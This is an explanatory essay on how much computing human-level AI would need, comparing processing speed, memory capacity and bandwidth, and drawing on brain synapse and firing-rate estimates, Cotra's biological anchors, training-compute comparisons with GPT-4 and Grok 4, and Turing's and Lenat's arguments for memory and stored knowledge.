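# How much computing human-level intelligence needs: processing speed versus memory and stored knowledge

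## Speed, total work, memory and bandwidth: the quantities being estimated

The hardware requirement for human-level intelligence is the amount of computing equipment a machine would need to match what a person can do with a brain. Forecasts of artificial intelligence have relied on estimates of it for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both tried to predict when computers would become "equivalent" to the brain, and *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed their numbers and many others. The estimates mostly assume that the right program exists and ask how big a computer it would need. The standard objection is that hardware is not enough, because someone also has to write or train the software.

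Most estimates of the computing needed for human-level intelligence are given in operations per second. A computer is also limited by how much data it can store and how fast it can access that data. The dispute is largely over which of these three limits a human-level machine would reach first.

### Operations, memory and bandwidth

The unit of total computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. Throughput is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, written FLOP/s. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the hardware side of AI forecasting, compares total work to a distance, which doesn't determine the journey time unless the vehicle is known. A job of 1e18 FLOP (a 1 followed by eighteen zeros) takes about 17 minutes on a machine that runs at 1e15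 FLOP/s and about eleven and a half days on one that runs at 1e12 FLOP/s.

A machine can be "powerful enough" for real-time operation, meaning it performs a task at least as fast as a person does, or for eventual completion, meaning it finishes a task or a whole course of learning at whatever speed it can. Only real-time operation requires a minimum throughput.

Memory capacity is the number of bits or bytes a system can hold at once (a byte is eight bits). Letting a system run longer can partly make up for too little memory, but it helps less than it does with too little speed. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he had no room to store the strengths of all the simulated connections, which would have taken about 10,000 terabytes. He made up for the missing memory with extra arithmetic, regenerating the simulated anatomy at every time step.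 Memory can also replace arithmetic. A giant look-up table with the right response to every possible situation would need hardly any arithmetic but an absurd amount of storage.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor. If data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle, which *Transformative AI and Compute* describes as common in modern computers. Carlsmith agrees that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck. He still focuses on them, partly to keep the project manageable, and assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate. His figures alone are therefore not enough to determine which actual computers would be sufficient.

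### Parameters, tokens and mixture-of-experts models

A neural network, the kind of program behind present-day AI, stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Inference is running the finished model. Training takes far more computation than running the model once. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

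Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and a conventional ("dense") model uses nearly all of its parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, this takes two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition.

A mixture-of-experts model breaks that link between size and work. Many of its layers contain a set of separate blocks of parameters, called "experts", where a dense model would have one big block. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Some other parts of the model run for every token. Training determines which tokens go to which experts, and nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to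 stay in memory. A model's total parameters are therefore all those it keeps in memory, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to produce one token.

Two invented models make the difference concrete. Suppose that each has 100 billion parameters and that each parameter takes up one byte.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
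| Active parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Memory capacity for the parameters | 100 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes |
| Work per token | 2e11 FLOP | 2e10 FLOP |
| Parameter data read per token, serving one user | 100 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes |

At ten tokens per second, the dense model needs 2e12 FLOP/s and 1,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The mixture-of-experts model needs a tenth of each but the same amount of memory. Its bandwidth saving shrinks when a server handles many users together, because their tokens use different experts and the server ends up reading most of them, though it can share each read among several users. Anyone who says a model is "as big as" some fraction of the brain therefore has to specify whether they mean total or active parameters.

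People compare the sizes of models and brains by matching parameters with synapses, the connections between brain cells. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) treats synapses as the main source of the brain's effective parameters, but warns against comparing sizes directly before models can perform all the tasks that animals can. Storage capacity, the most that synapses or parameters could hold, may also be far larger than stored content, the information a brain or model has learned.

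### Neurons, synapses and firing rates

Neurons are cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, where it may make the receiving neurons more or less likely to fire. Brain-based estimates start from the number of neurons, the number of synapses and how often the neurons fire.

The usual count of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, from which he calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. A later study of five elderly women's brains, using the same counting technique, gives 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals meet only at about 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The older textbook figure of 100 billion seems not to come from any particular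 study. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found published values as low as 30 billion and reached 138 billion by adding up the highest counts for each region.

This has a limited effect on hardware estimates, which depend mainly on the number of synapses. Most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with only a handful of synapses each. The synapse count is much less certain than the neuron count.

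The common round figure for the number of synapses in the human brain is 1e14, and 1e15 is a high one. *Scale of the Human Brain*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, estimates that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has 1.4e14 synapses, based on 20 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each. Good measurements for the rest of the brain are lacking, so the group guesses the total from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (80%) and energy use (44%). This gives a total 1.3 to 2.3 times the neocortex's count, or 1.8e14 to 3.2e14.

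Estimating the number of synapses from their density gives a higher figure. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, takes the human neocortex to be 190,000 square millimetres in area and 2.5 millimetres thick, with 7e8 synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives 3.3e14 synapses in the neocortex alone. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses nearly the same density, 6.6e8 per cubic millimetre. Applying AI Impacts' multipliers to Lennie's figures gives roughly 4e14 to 8e14 synapses for the whole brain. So 1e14 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, quite possibly a low one, and 1e15 is not unreasonable.

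The average firing rate is the most surprising of the three numbers because it is around one spike per second or less, although electrodes can record individual neurons firing a hundred times a second. Lennie estimated it from the cortex's energy use. From the glucose the cortex consumes, he calculated that it has 3.4e21 molecules a minute of ATP, the molecule that powers cells. About half goes to the pumps that keep neurons electrically charged. Most of that half maintains resting cells, which leaves roughly 3.9e20 molecules a minute to restore the balance after spikes. The pumps use about 2.2e9 molecules per spike, so the cortex's 19 billion neurons can average 0.16 spikes per second each. If every doubtful assumption is set to reduce the energy needed per spike, the estimate rises to 0.94. On his central figures, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

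Direct recordings give higher rates. Katlowitz (2025) recorded neurons during brain surgery and found averages of 1.6 spikes per second in the hippocampus and 2.5 in the temporal cortex. But electrodes pick up active neurons and miss quiet ones. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that about 90% of neurons are nearly silent in such experiments, so recorded averages may be about ten times too high. Dividing the surgical figures by ten gives about 0.2, close to Lennie's figure, though this correction is very rough. AI Impacts estimates 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 and considers the 100 per second in some older estimates too high.

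Low firing rates also make the brain loosely resemble a mixture-of-experts model. All its synapses are always present, but on Lennie's figures the cortex has enough energy for only about one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at any moment.

### What counts as human-level

Estimating how much computing a machine needs requires deciding which human performance it has to match. Carlsmith treats a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs, and his examples have deadlines, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. Dividing the total FLOP a task needs by its time limit gives the required FLOP/s.

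In a conversation test, such as the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine must pass for a person in typed exchanges with a judge. Speed matters because the machine has to reply promptly. It needs broad knowledge, but only as deep as the judge's questions require, and it does not have to learn anything lasting from the conversation.

Doing most jobs is a different requirement. A single system that could step into any occupation would need knowledge of many trades, more than any one person has. Separate copies that each learned one trade would need only about as much knowledge each as one person, but they would have to keep learning for months, as new employees do. Carlsmith's standard is closer to the separate copies. It requires a computing budget big enough for any one task a human brain can perform, but not a "superbrain" ready for all of them.

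The highest bar in common use is the ability to do original science, sometimes at the level of a particular person, such as the mathematician John von Neumann. Deadlines matter least for this standard, because a proof is just as valid if it takes ten years instead of one. Eventual completion is therefore a sensible test for a scientist, though not for a conversation partner, who has to reply promptly. It is much harder to say how much stored knowledge original work requires.

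An easier test of intelligence does not necessarily require a smaller machine. A very large model trained on an enormous amount of text might pass a conversation test through size alone. Original science might have to wait for a better algorithm, which might turn out to be compact.

### Sufficient, necessary, first and optimised

The computing a human brain does to perform a task is enough for that task, but it may be much more than the task needs. Carlsmith compares this to studying the only known brick bridge, which might show a builder that 100,000 bricks are enough but not whether 20,000 would also do. His conclusion that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, therefore sets no minimum. One of his advisers, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources.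 For those tasks, the amount that is enough would be close to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

We can also infer little from the brain about how inefficient the first human-level machine will be. Its builders may run it on a huge cluster because they have not yet had time to make it efficient, and the same abilities may later fit on far less hardware. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a study by the OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in which newer methods trained a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computing. That result covers only training on one benchmark, so we can't use it to predict how quickly the computing needed to run a human-level system would fall. The first version's requirements help estimate when such a system could appear, while the optimised version's requirements help estimate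 how many people could eventually own one.

### The competing answers

Some people think a human-level machine mainly needs speed, about as many operations per second as it takes to do the brain's work. Others think it mainly needs enough memory to hold what a person has learned, and that a slow processor would only make it take longer. A more optimistic view is that one high-end graphics card, which draws the images in a gaming computer and also suits AI arithmetic, would supply enough of both for a well-designed program. Others think bandwidth is the limit, because a processor can't use knowledge that it can't read from memory in time. Another view is that reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge, so a fairly small program could look up most of the facts it needs.

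## Running in real time versus completing the learning eventually

Growing up takes a person about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds. At Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, that comes to about 1e24 FLOP. Dividing that total by a machine's FLOP/s gives the number of seconds it would need to do the same work.

A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s takes the same 32 years. One that runs at 1e12 FLOP/s takes 1e12 seconds, about 32,000 years, and one that runs at 1e18 FLOP/s takes a million seconds, a little under twelve days. All three eventually complete the learning, though 32,000 years is too long to wait. A thousand of the slow machines working together would cut that to 32 years, provided the work can be divided among them.

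Extra time can't make up for a shortage of memory, as it can for slow processing. Suppose that what a machine has to learn takes up 10 terabytes even after the best possible compression, and the machine can hold only 1 terabyte. It would overwrite old knowledge with new, or keep a cruder version of everything, and its performance would level off below the target.

Neural networks level off in roughly this way. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses a formula that OpenAI researchers fitted to language models in 2020. It predicts a model's loss, which is a measure of its prediction errors:

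$L(N, D) = \left[(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + D_c/D\right]^{\alpha_D}$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants that come from experiments. If D grows without limit, the second term disappears and the loss approaches $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$. With the same training method, only a bigger network can get below that floor. For language models the exponent $\alpha_N$ was about 0.076, so ten times as many parameters lower the floor by about 16%. A better training method might reach a lower loss with the same memory.

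### Buying memory with time

Whether a machine can eventually finish depends on its disk capacity as well as its fast memory, because it can keep a model that doesn't fit in fast memory on disk and read it in a piece at a time. If the model takes up 1 terabyte and the disk delivers 5 gigabytes per second, one full pass through the parameters takes 200 seconds. A dense model needs one such pass per token, so a sentence of twenty tokens would take over an hour, but it would be the same sentence that a faster machine produces.

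Slow storage delays learning less than it delays conversation, because a training program can run many examples through each piece of the model while that piece is in fast memory. A person might take in roughly a billion tokens of language by adulthood. Reading the whole terabyte model again for each token would take 6,300 years, but reading it once for every million tokens would take 1,000 passes, or 2.3 days. Training also has to go back through the parameters and write the changed ones to disk, so a week is more realistic. The arithmetic would take longer, about 70 days at 1e15 FLOP/s, because training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, for a total of 6e21 FLOP with one byte per parameter.

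Big batches need a lot of working memory for intermediate results, but a machine can recalculate some of those results instead of storing them, much as Izhikevich regenerated his simulated connections. A training program normally saves the output of every layer of the network, because it needs those outputs later to calculate how to adjust the parameters. With gradient checkpointing, it saves the output of only every tenth layer of a hundred-layer network and recalculates the others when it needs them. It then holds about twenty layers' outputs at once and does about a third more arithmetic.

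In theory this trade can go much further. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, proved in *Simulating Time with Square-Root Space* (2025) that whatever a multitape Turing machine does in t steps, another can do with memory proportional to √(t log t). A multitape Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several long tapes. For fifty years the best general result had saved only a factor of log t. A computation of a trillion steps could fill up to about a trillion squares of tape, while Williams's bound is about six million, times a constant.

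The proof cuts the computation into blocks of B steps. A machine can change only about B squares in B steps, so about B bits are enough to describe what a block did, and each block depends on the results of a few earlier ones. These dependencies form a tree up to t/B levels deep. Storing one result of B bits at every level would take about t bits and save no memory. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to evaluate such trees that reuses the same memory at different levels, even while that memory still holds other data. Their method needs about B + (t/B) log B bits. The best choice of B is around √(t log t), which makes the two terms about equal.

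The method is slow because it recalculates the same things repeatedly. The upper bound on its running time is exponential in the memory it uses, so nobody would train a network this way.

The theorem also doesn't reduce the memory needed to store knowledge. Its memory count excludes the input, which stays available on a read-only tape. The machine can discard intermediate results because it can recompute them from the input, but a learner can't recompute a friend's telephone number once the paper it was written on is gone. A body of facts that amounts to K incompressible bits has 2^K possible versions. A memory of fewer than K bits has fewer possible states than that, so at least two versions must leave the machine in the same state, and it will give the same answers about both, however long it runs.

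A learner that kept recordings of everything it had experienced, and derived its knowledge afresh each time, would need far more memory than one that stored the knowledge itself. If the eyes deliver roughly 1e7 bits per second, 32 years of vision comes to 1e16 bits, or more than 1,000 terabytes.

### Where the clock matters

Some tasks require a minimum speed. If matching the brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s, a machine that runs at 1e12 FLOP/s needs 1,000 seconds for each second of human thought. A reply that takes a person three seconds would take the machine 50 minutes, which is too slow for conversation but fast enough for correspondence. A robot can have even less time to respond, because a falling cup reaches the floor in under a second. Processing what the robot sees also requires a minimum speed. A camera with a million pixels and 30 frames per second produces 3e7 pixel values per second, so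 performing ten operations on each value takes 3e8 operations per second, not counting the computing needed to decide what to do.

A machine that learns from the live world also has to keep up with it. The slow machine could study a recording of someone's childhood slowly, but a recording doesn't respond to the learner. Children drop things, ask questions and annoy people, and they learn from the results. In a live setting, a machine a thousand times too slow would have to ignore 999 of every 1,000 seconds.

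The same limit applies to very fast machines. A computer that runs at 1e18 FLOP/s could do the arithmetic of a human upbringing in twelve days, but it couldn't observe 32 years of other people's reactions in that time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software it uses, may limit the AI. Language models have largely avoided this problem by learning from existing text, which they can read as fast as the hardware allows.

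### Steps that have to come in order

Dividing FLOP by FLOP/s assumes that a big machine can work on all parts of the job at once. Learning arguably doesn't allow this, because learners build new abstractions out of old ones. A child memorises the one-digit multiplication table and then uses it for long multiplication. A learner can skip a step only by getting its result from somewhere else, such as a teacher, a genome or a trained network. If this is right, there is some minimum number of steps between knowing nothing and knowing what an adult knows, and extra processors can't reduce it.

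People who make this argument compare learning to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. A map of 200 cities contains all the information needed for the answer, but trying every route would take longer than the universe has existed. Having all the data therefore doesn't remove the need for computation. The comparison is weakened by the fact that learning seldom needs the perfect answer, and good methods find routes within 2 or 3% of the shortest through millions of cities. It still makes it likely that learning needs some minimum amount of computation, but doesn't establish how much.

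If the brain's neurons can go through about 100 steps per second, an upbringing contains at most about 1e11 steps in a row. A processor that does a billion or more simple operations per second could do 1e11 of them in sequence in under two minutes. But one step of a brain-sized network takes an enormous number of operations spread across many chips, which have to exchange results before the next step can start. Finishing in twelve days would require 100,000 such steps per second, or one every 10 microseconds, which would be extremely hard to engineer. Having to run the steps in order is no obstacle for the machine that takes 32,000 years, but it makes the twelve-day figure doubtful.

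A machine may also need fewer steps than a brain, because it can gather experience in parallel. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and, by playing huge numbers of games against itself, learned in less than a day to play better than the best existing program. It rediscovered much of what people had worked out over centuries. A machine can learn this way wherever it can practise in a good simulation. Such simulations exist for board games and a lot of programming but not, so far, for most of biology.

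### Total learning compute as the requirement

Some forecasters treat the total computing used in training, rather than FLOP/s or memory, as the main requirement. The best-known example is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. "Transformative" AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford them. She based the training estimate on six "anchors", each of which ties the requirement to something in biology.

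The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that it sets the training requirement equal to the computing a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which is the 1e24 FLOP calculated above. Cotra's median for this anchor is much higher, about 1e28 FLOP according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, because she allowed for machine learning being less efficient than a child's brain. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

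Her neural-network anchors take the brain's processing power as the size of the model, then ask how much data a network of that size would need. The calculation is roughly:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the seconds per example the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. A second is plenty for predicting the next word, but the horizon for running a company might be months. As an invented example, if a model uses 1e15 FLOP per second of experience and needs 1e14 examples, training takes 1e29 FLOP with a one-second horizon and 1e35 with a million-second horizon. CeSIA gives Cotra's results as about 1e32 FLOP for short horizons, 1e34 for medium and 1e37 for long ones, while other summaries give 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36.

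All of these are far above the lifetime anchor, mainly because of the number of training examples. A childhood lasts only 1e9 seconds, and the scaling formulas imply that a network as big as a brain needs much more data than that, though how much more is very uncertain. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a shorter calculation that relies heavily on Cotra's, starts from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second of brain activity and arrives at networks of 2e12 to 2e16 parameters. These would need between 1e12 and 1e26 data points, a range of fourteen orders of magnitude that excludes very little. For comparison, GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, had trained on 3e11 tokens. The estimate is also an upper bound and assumes no significant improvement in algorithms for decades.

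Horizon length is the most disputed part of Cotra's method. A learner that gets one reward per year needs years of experience to improve, but networks can learn from every token they predict and apply much of what they learn to longer tasks. If this transfer works well enough, the long-horizon anchor overestimates how much data training requires.

A rival approach does without horizons and proposes that the ability of a well-designed brain or network tracks the total computing used to train it. By maturity, a honey bee's brain has performed about 1e17 operations, a cat's 2e21 and a raven's 2e22, while a human brain reaches about 1e25 if its operations are converted to those of present-day networks. A 2022 forecast based on this approach put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at about 75%. The approach also assumes that a network's storage grows roughly in proportion to its training data,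 so total computing isn't sufficient by itself.

The evidence for it is a ranking that depends heavily on what the ranker finds impressive. OpenAI's VPT, a program that learned the video game Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of video, used about 5e22 FLOP, more than a raven. It can make diamond tools in the game, but it is hard to think of a test that would fairly compare it with a raven. The correlation across eight orders of magnitude from bee to human is believable, but the scale isn't precise enough to date anything to within a few years.

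Cotra's headline forecast centred on the 2050s. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no longer finds that plausible and attributes the error mostly to effective compute, which grew faster each year than Cotra had assumed. Effective compute is the computing that developers buy multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the amount of computing needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The error Alexander identifies is easier to measure, since anyone can check how fast spending and chip prices moved. But a forecast can be wrong about both, and correcting the growth rates would not confirm that the computing needed is 1e32 or 1e34.

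### Training runs larger than a lifetime

The lifetime figure is easier to test because developers have already trained models with more compute than that. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The number of human upbringings these totals equal varies widely across Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, which runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

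| Assumed speed of the brain | One upbringing | GPT-4, in upbringings | Grok 4, in upbringings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e22 FLOP | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 FLOP | 20 | 500 |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 FLOP | 0.2 | 5 |

On the middle estimate of the human brain's speed, 1e15 FLOP/s, GPT-4 was trained with twenty childhoods' worth of computing and Grok 4 with five hundred. Neither could take over most people's jobs when it was released. One childhood's worth, about 1e24 FLOP, was therefore not enough with the methods of those years, and the view that total computing settles the matter regardless of method looks wrong. A better method might still make 1e24 FLOP enough. The human brain would itself be an example if the middle estimate is right. If the right figure is 1e17 FLOP/s, GPT-4 had less than one childhood's worth of computing, and most of the excess disappears.

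The excess doesn't show that these models lacked memory either. The learning method may have been wasteful. The models also trained on far more material than any person encounters, in dozens of languages, whereas a child uses all of its computing on the experience of one life. A third possibility is that the models had too few parameters, and DeepMind tested something close to this in 2022. It trained two language models with the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had only 70 billion but trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better, which suggests that large models at that level of compute were short of training rather than parameters. This result applies only to a fixed amount of compute. With unlimited time, the bigger network should do better because it can reach a lower error.

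Cotra's anchors have not had a comparable test. Grok 4's training run still used 20 times less compute than her median for the lifetime anchor and 200,000 times less than the short-horizon figure that CeSIA gives. Those gaps are somewhat exaggerated because her estimates are based on 2020 algorithms, and newer methods get more out of each FLOP.

### Why a person's training looks so cheap

Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. This ratio doesn't depend on the brain's FLOP/s, which cancels out.

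*AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, assumes that a transformative AI system takes 1e30 FLOP to train and 1e14 FLOP/s to run. Training would then take as much computation as running one copy for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years. This ratio of training to use is more than ten million times higher than the engineer's. If training took a year, the same hardware could then run several hundred million copies for a year.

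Karnofsky took these figures from Cotra's framework, with assumptions that suit an early arrival, and real models have had much lower ratios. Training takes three times as many FLOP per token as running, so training GPT-3 on 3e11 tokens took as much compute as generating 9e11 tokens of output. Generating that many would take about 28,000 years at one token per second.

The remaining difference comes from assuming a brain-sized network. The Chinchilla experiments suggest that about 20 training tokens per parameter is the best use of a computing budget. A network with 1e14 parameters, one for each synapse by a common round estimate, would then need 2e15 tokens. Training it would take about 1.2e30 FLOP. Running it at one token per second would take 2e14 FLOP/s, so the training compute could run it for about 190 million years, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. The hundreds of millions therefore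 result largely from assuming that a bigger network needs proportionally more data.

Amodei's more recent description gives an intermediate figure. He expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training took three months (a guess), a million copies would do 2.5 to 25 million person-years of work in the same time.

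On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman attributed the human figure to mortality. A developer who trains a network for twice as long pays about twice as much, but an animal that stays a child for twice as long must survive twice as many years before it can reproduce, and the yearly risks of death compound. If 2% of children died each year, about two thirds would survive a 20-year childhood, 13% a 100-year childhood, and roughly one in 600 million a 1,000-year childhood. The Chinchilla rule would have a brain-sized network train on the 2e15 tokens above, which would take 63 million years at one token per second. On this account, animals are badly undertrained for the size of their brains. Shulman adds that brains also learn more efficiently than present models.

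Mortality is surely part of the answer, but may not be most of it. People who practise a skill often stop improving after some years, which is odd if their brains would need millions more years of learning to reach their potential, though ageing and boredom could account for some of that. The Chinchilla rule was also measured on transformers, the type of network behind language models, and there is no strong reason to expect the cortex to follow it. Finally, the estimate of millions of years counts each synapse as a full parameter. If the brain's effective capacity is much smaller, the ideal amount of learning is much smaller too.

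Another explanation is that a newborn's brain is not an untrained network, because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra's evolution anchor counts all the computing done by nervous systems in that time. Counting it as part of a person's training would make the ratio of 20 meaningless. However, the human genome holds only about 7.5e8 bytes, as *Fermi estimate of future training runs* points out, so it can't contain separate settings for 1e14 synapses. It could contain some instincts and a very good learning procedure. That makes evolution's contribution more like designing a training algorithm, which a developer has to do once, than like the training itself.

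Some of the gap also arises because a training run can cover more skills than one person learns. Twenty years of upbringing produce one engineer, while one training run may produce a model that can also do legal work, translate and write advertisements. Dividing the training computation among a thousand occupations would remove three of the seven orders of magnitude between the engineer and Karnofsky's figure. Differences in learning algorithms probably account for much of the rest, although nobody has shown which ones matter.

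If AI developers could bring their ratio down to 20, a machine just fast enough to run a human-level system in real time could also train one from scratch in 20 years. Twenty such machines could do it in one year, to the extent that the training steps could run in parallel, and training would no longer require a giant data centre. If the ratio stays in the millions, only a few organisations will be able to train such systems, but anyone who gets the finished parameters will still be able to run them.

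## The case for memory: storage and learned knowledge as the main requirement

Alan Turing ranked memory above speed before anyone had run a stored-program computer. In *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Turing (1947) described the ACE, a machine that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was then designing. He called proper storage "the key to the problem" of the digital computer, and thought a machine would need far more of it than was then available before it could show real intelligence. He thought speed would make a machine commercially worthwhile, but considered storage "the more fundamental requirement" because a machine with a small memory could do only trivial things.

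The lecture also explains why memory matters so much. Turing had shown in the 1930s that one fixed mechanism, the universal machine, can imitate any other machine if its tape holds a description of that machine. All the complexity of the imitated machine goes onto the tape. If a computer can imitate a mind at all, most of the difference between a clever machine and a stupid one could therefore be in what their memories hold. Turing also thought machines had a reputation for rigidity because they had always lacked the storage to exercise any discretion. A machine with enough memory could rewrite its own instructions as it gained experience.

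Turing's planned computer, the ACE, was to store data as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury, 1,024 bits to a tube. Two hundred tubes would hold about 200,000 bits, which Turing thought was probably comparable with the memory of a minnow. He put the human brain at about 10 billion bits, 50,000 times as much, but thought it used most of that for visual impressions and other wasteful purposes. He hoped to make real progress with a few million bits, especially in a limited field such as chess.

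Turing wanted this memory to be available "at reasonably short notice", so he was asking for speed as well as capacity. On a tape with three million entries, a machine would have to wind past an average of a million to reach the next one it needed. Books would be better, but a machine that fetched one every millisecond from ten metres away would use 1e10 watts, about half of Britain's power consumption. Electronic valves were fast enough, but storing a single novel in them would cost many millions of pounds. His lecture therefore also supports the view that the speed of reading memory is the limit.

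### Turing's billion bits

Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed his conversation test, the "imitation game", and guessed how much memory a machine would need to play it. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 1e10 to 1e15 bits. He favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than 1e9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and about 6,000 times the memory of the Manchester computer he was using, which held about 165,000 bits.

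Turing thought that computers probably didn't need to be any faster. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he counted this as a margin of safety.

This is the weakest step in his argument, because it compares one component with one neuron. The brain's billions of neurons all work at the same time, while the computers of 1950 did roughly one thing at a time. The ACE would have taken about two milliseconds to multiply two numbers, or 500 multiplications per second. Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is two trillion times higher. Turing's claim is more reasonable if a program keeps its knowledge as separate entries and looks up a few of them for each reply, since such a program needs little arithmetic however much it stores. But in a dense neural network, a bigger memory also requires more arithmetic.

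Turing worried more about filling the memory than building it. He could write about a thousand bits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to roughly 1e9 bits, the same as his estimate of the storage needed. As a quicker way, he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

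The speed of teaching also limits how quickly a machine can acquire knowledge. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can only reward or punish, the pupil receives at most one bit of information each time. At one bit per second, conveying 1e9 bits would take 32 years. He therefore wanted to teach the machine in some kind of language as well. One version of his child machine would have logic built in, with definitions and propositions taking up most of its memory.

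### The knowledge principle and Cyc

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), the American computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that AI was held back by the lack of a large store of propositions. Their "knowledge principle" is that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about the subject, and that general reasoning methods contribute much less. They thought AI already had enough of those methods.

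Their best example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others began in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules. For the formula C20H43N, they listed how many candidate structures remained as the program used more sources of information.

| Information used | Candidate structures |
|---|---|
| Geometry alone | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
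| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a computer with 43 million processors could have made a blind search equally fast, but asking chemists for their knowledge was possible thirty years before such a computer would be. They regarded much knowledge as the saved results of past searches. Saving a result takes far less computing than searching again, so memory replaces computing. The example exaggerates the effect of knowledge, because mass spectrometry and magnetic resonance also supply measurements of the particular sample. The program's rules interpret those measurements and couldn't identify the molecule without them.

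Programs of this kind, called expert systems, could often do a narrow job competently with between 50 and 1,000 rules, but they failed badly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. People fall back on more general knowledge when their expertise doesn't cover a problem, and Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program would need the same breadth. Even reading requires general knowledge, since a reader has to know about statues and air travel to work out who was flying in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York".

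Lenat's experience with his program Eurisko also suggested that knowledge can run short before computing power does. Eurisko tried to discover new ideas in half a dozen fields and ran for several thousand hours of processor time. Lenat had expected processor time to be the limit, but he concluded that the program knew too little about the world. He had no version of Eurisko with more knowledge to check this diagnosis against.

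Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project he started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and encoded what each writer assumed the reader already knew. If a sentence mentioned that coke is used up in turning ore into metal, they recorded that coke and ore must be worth less than metal. They generalised this to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

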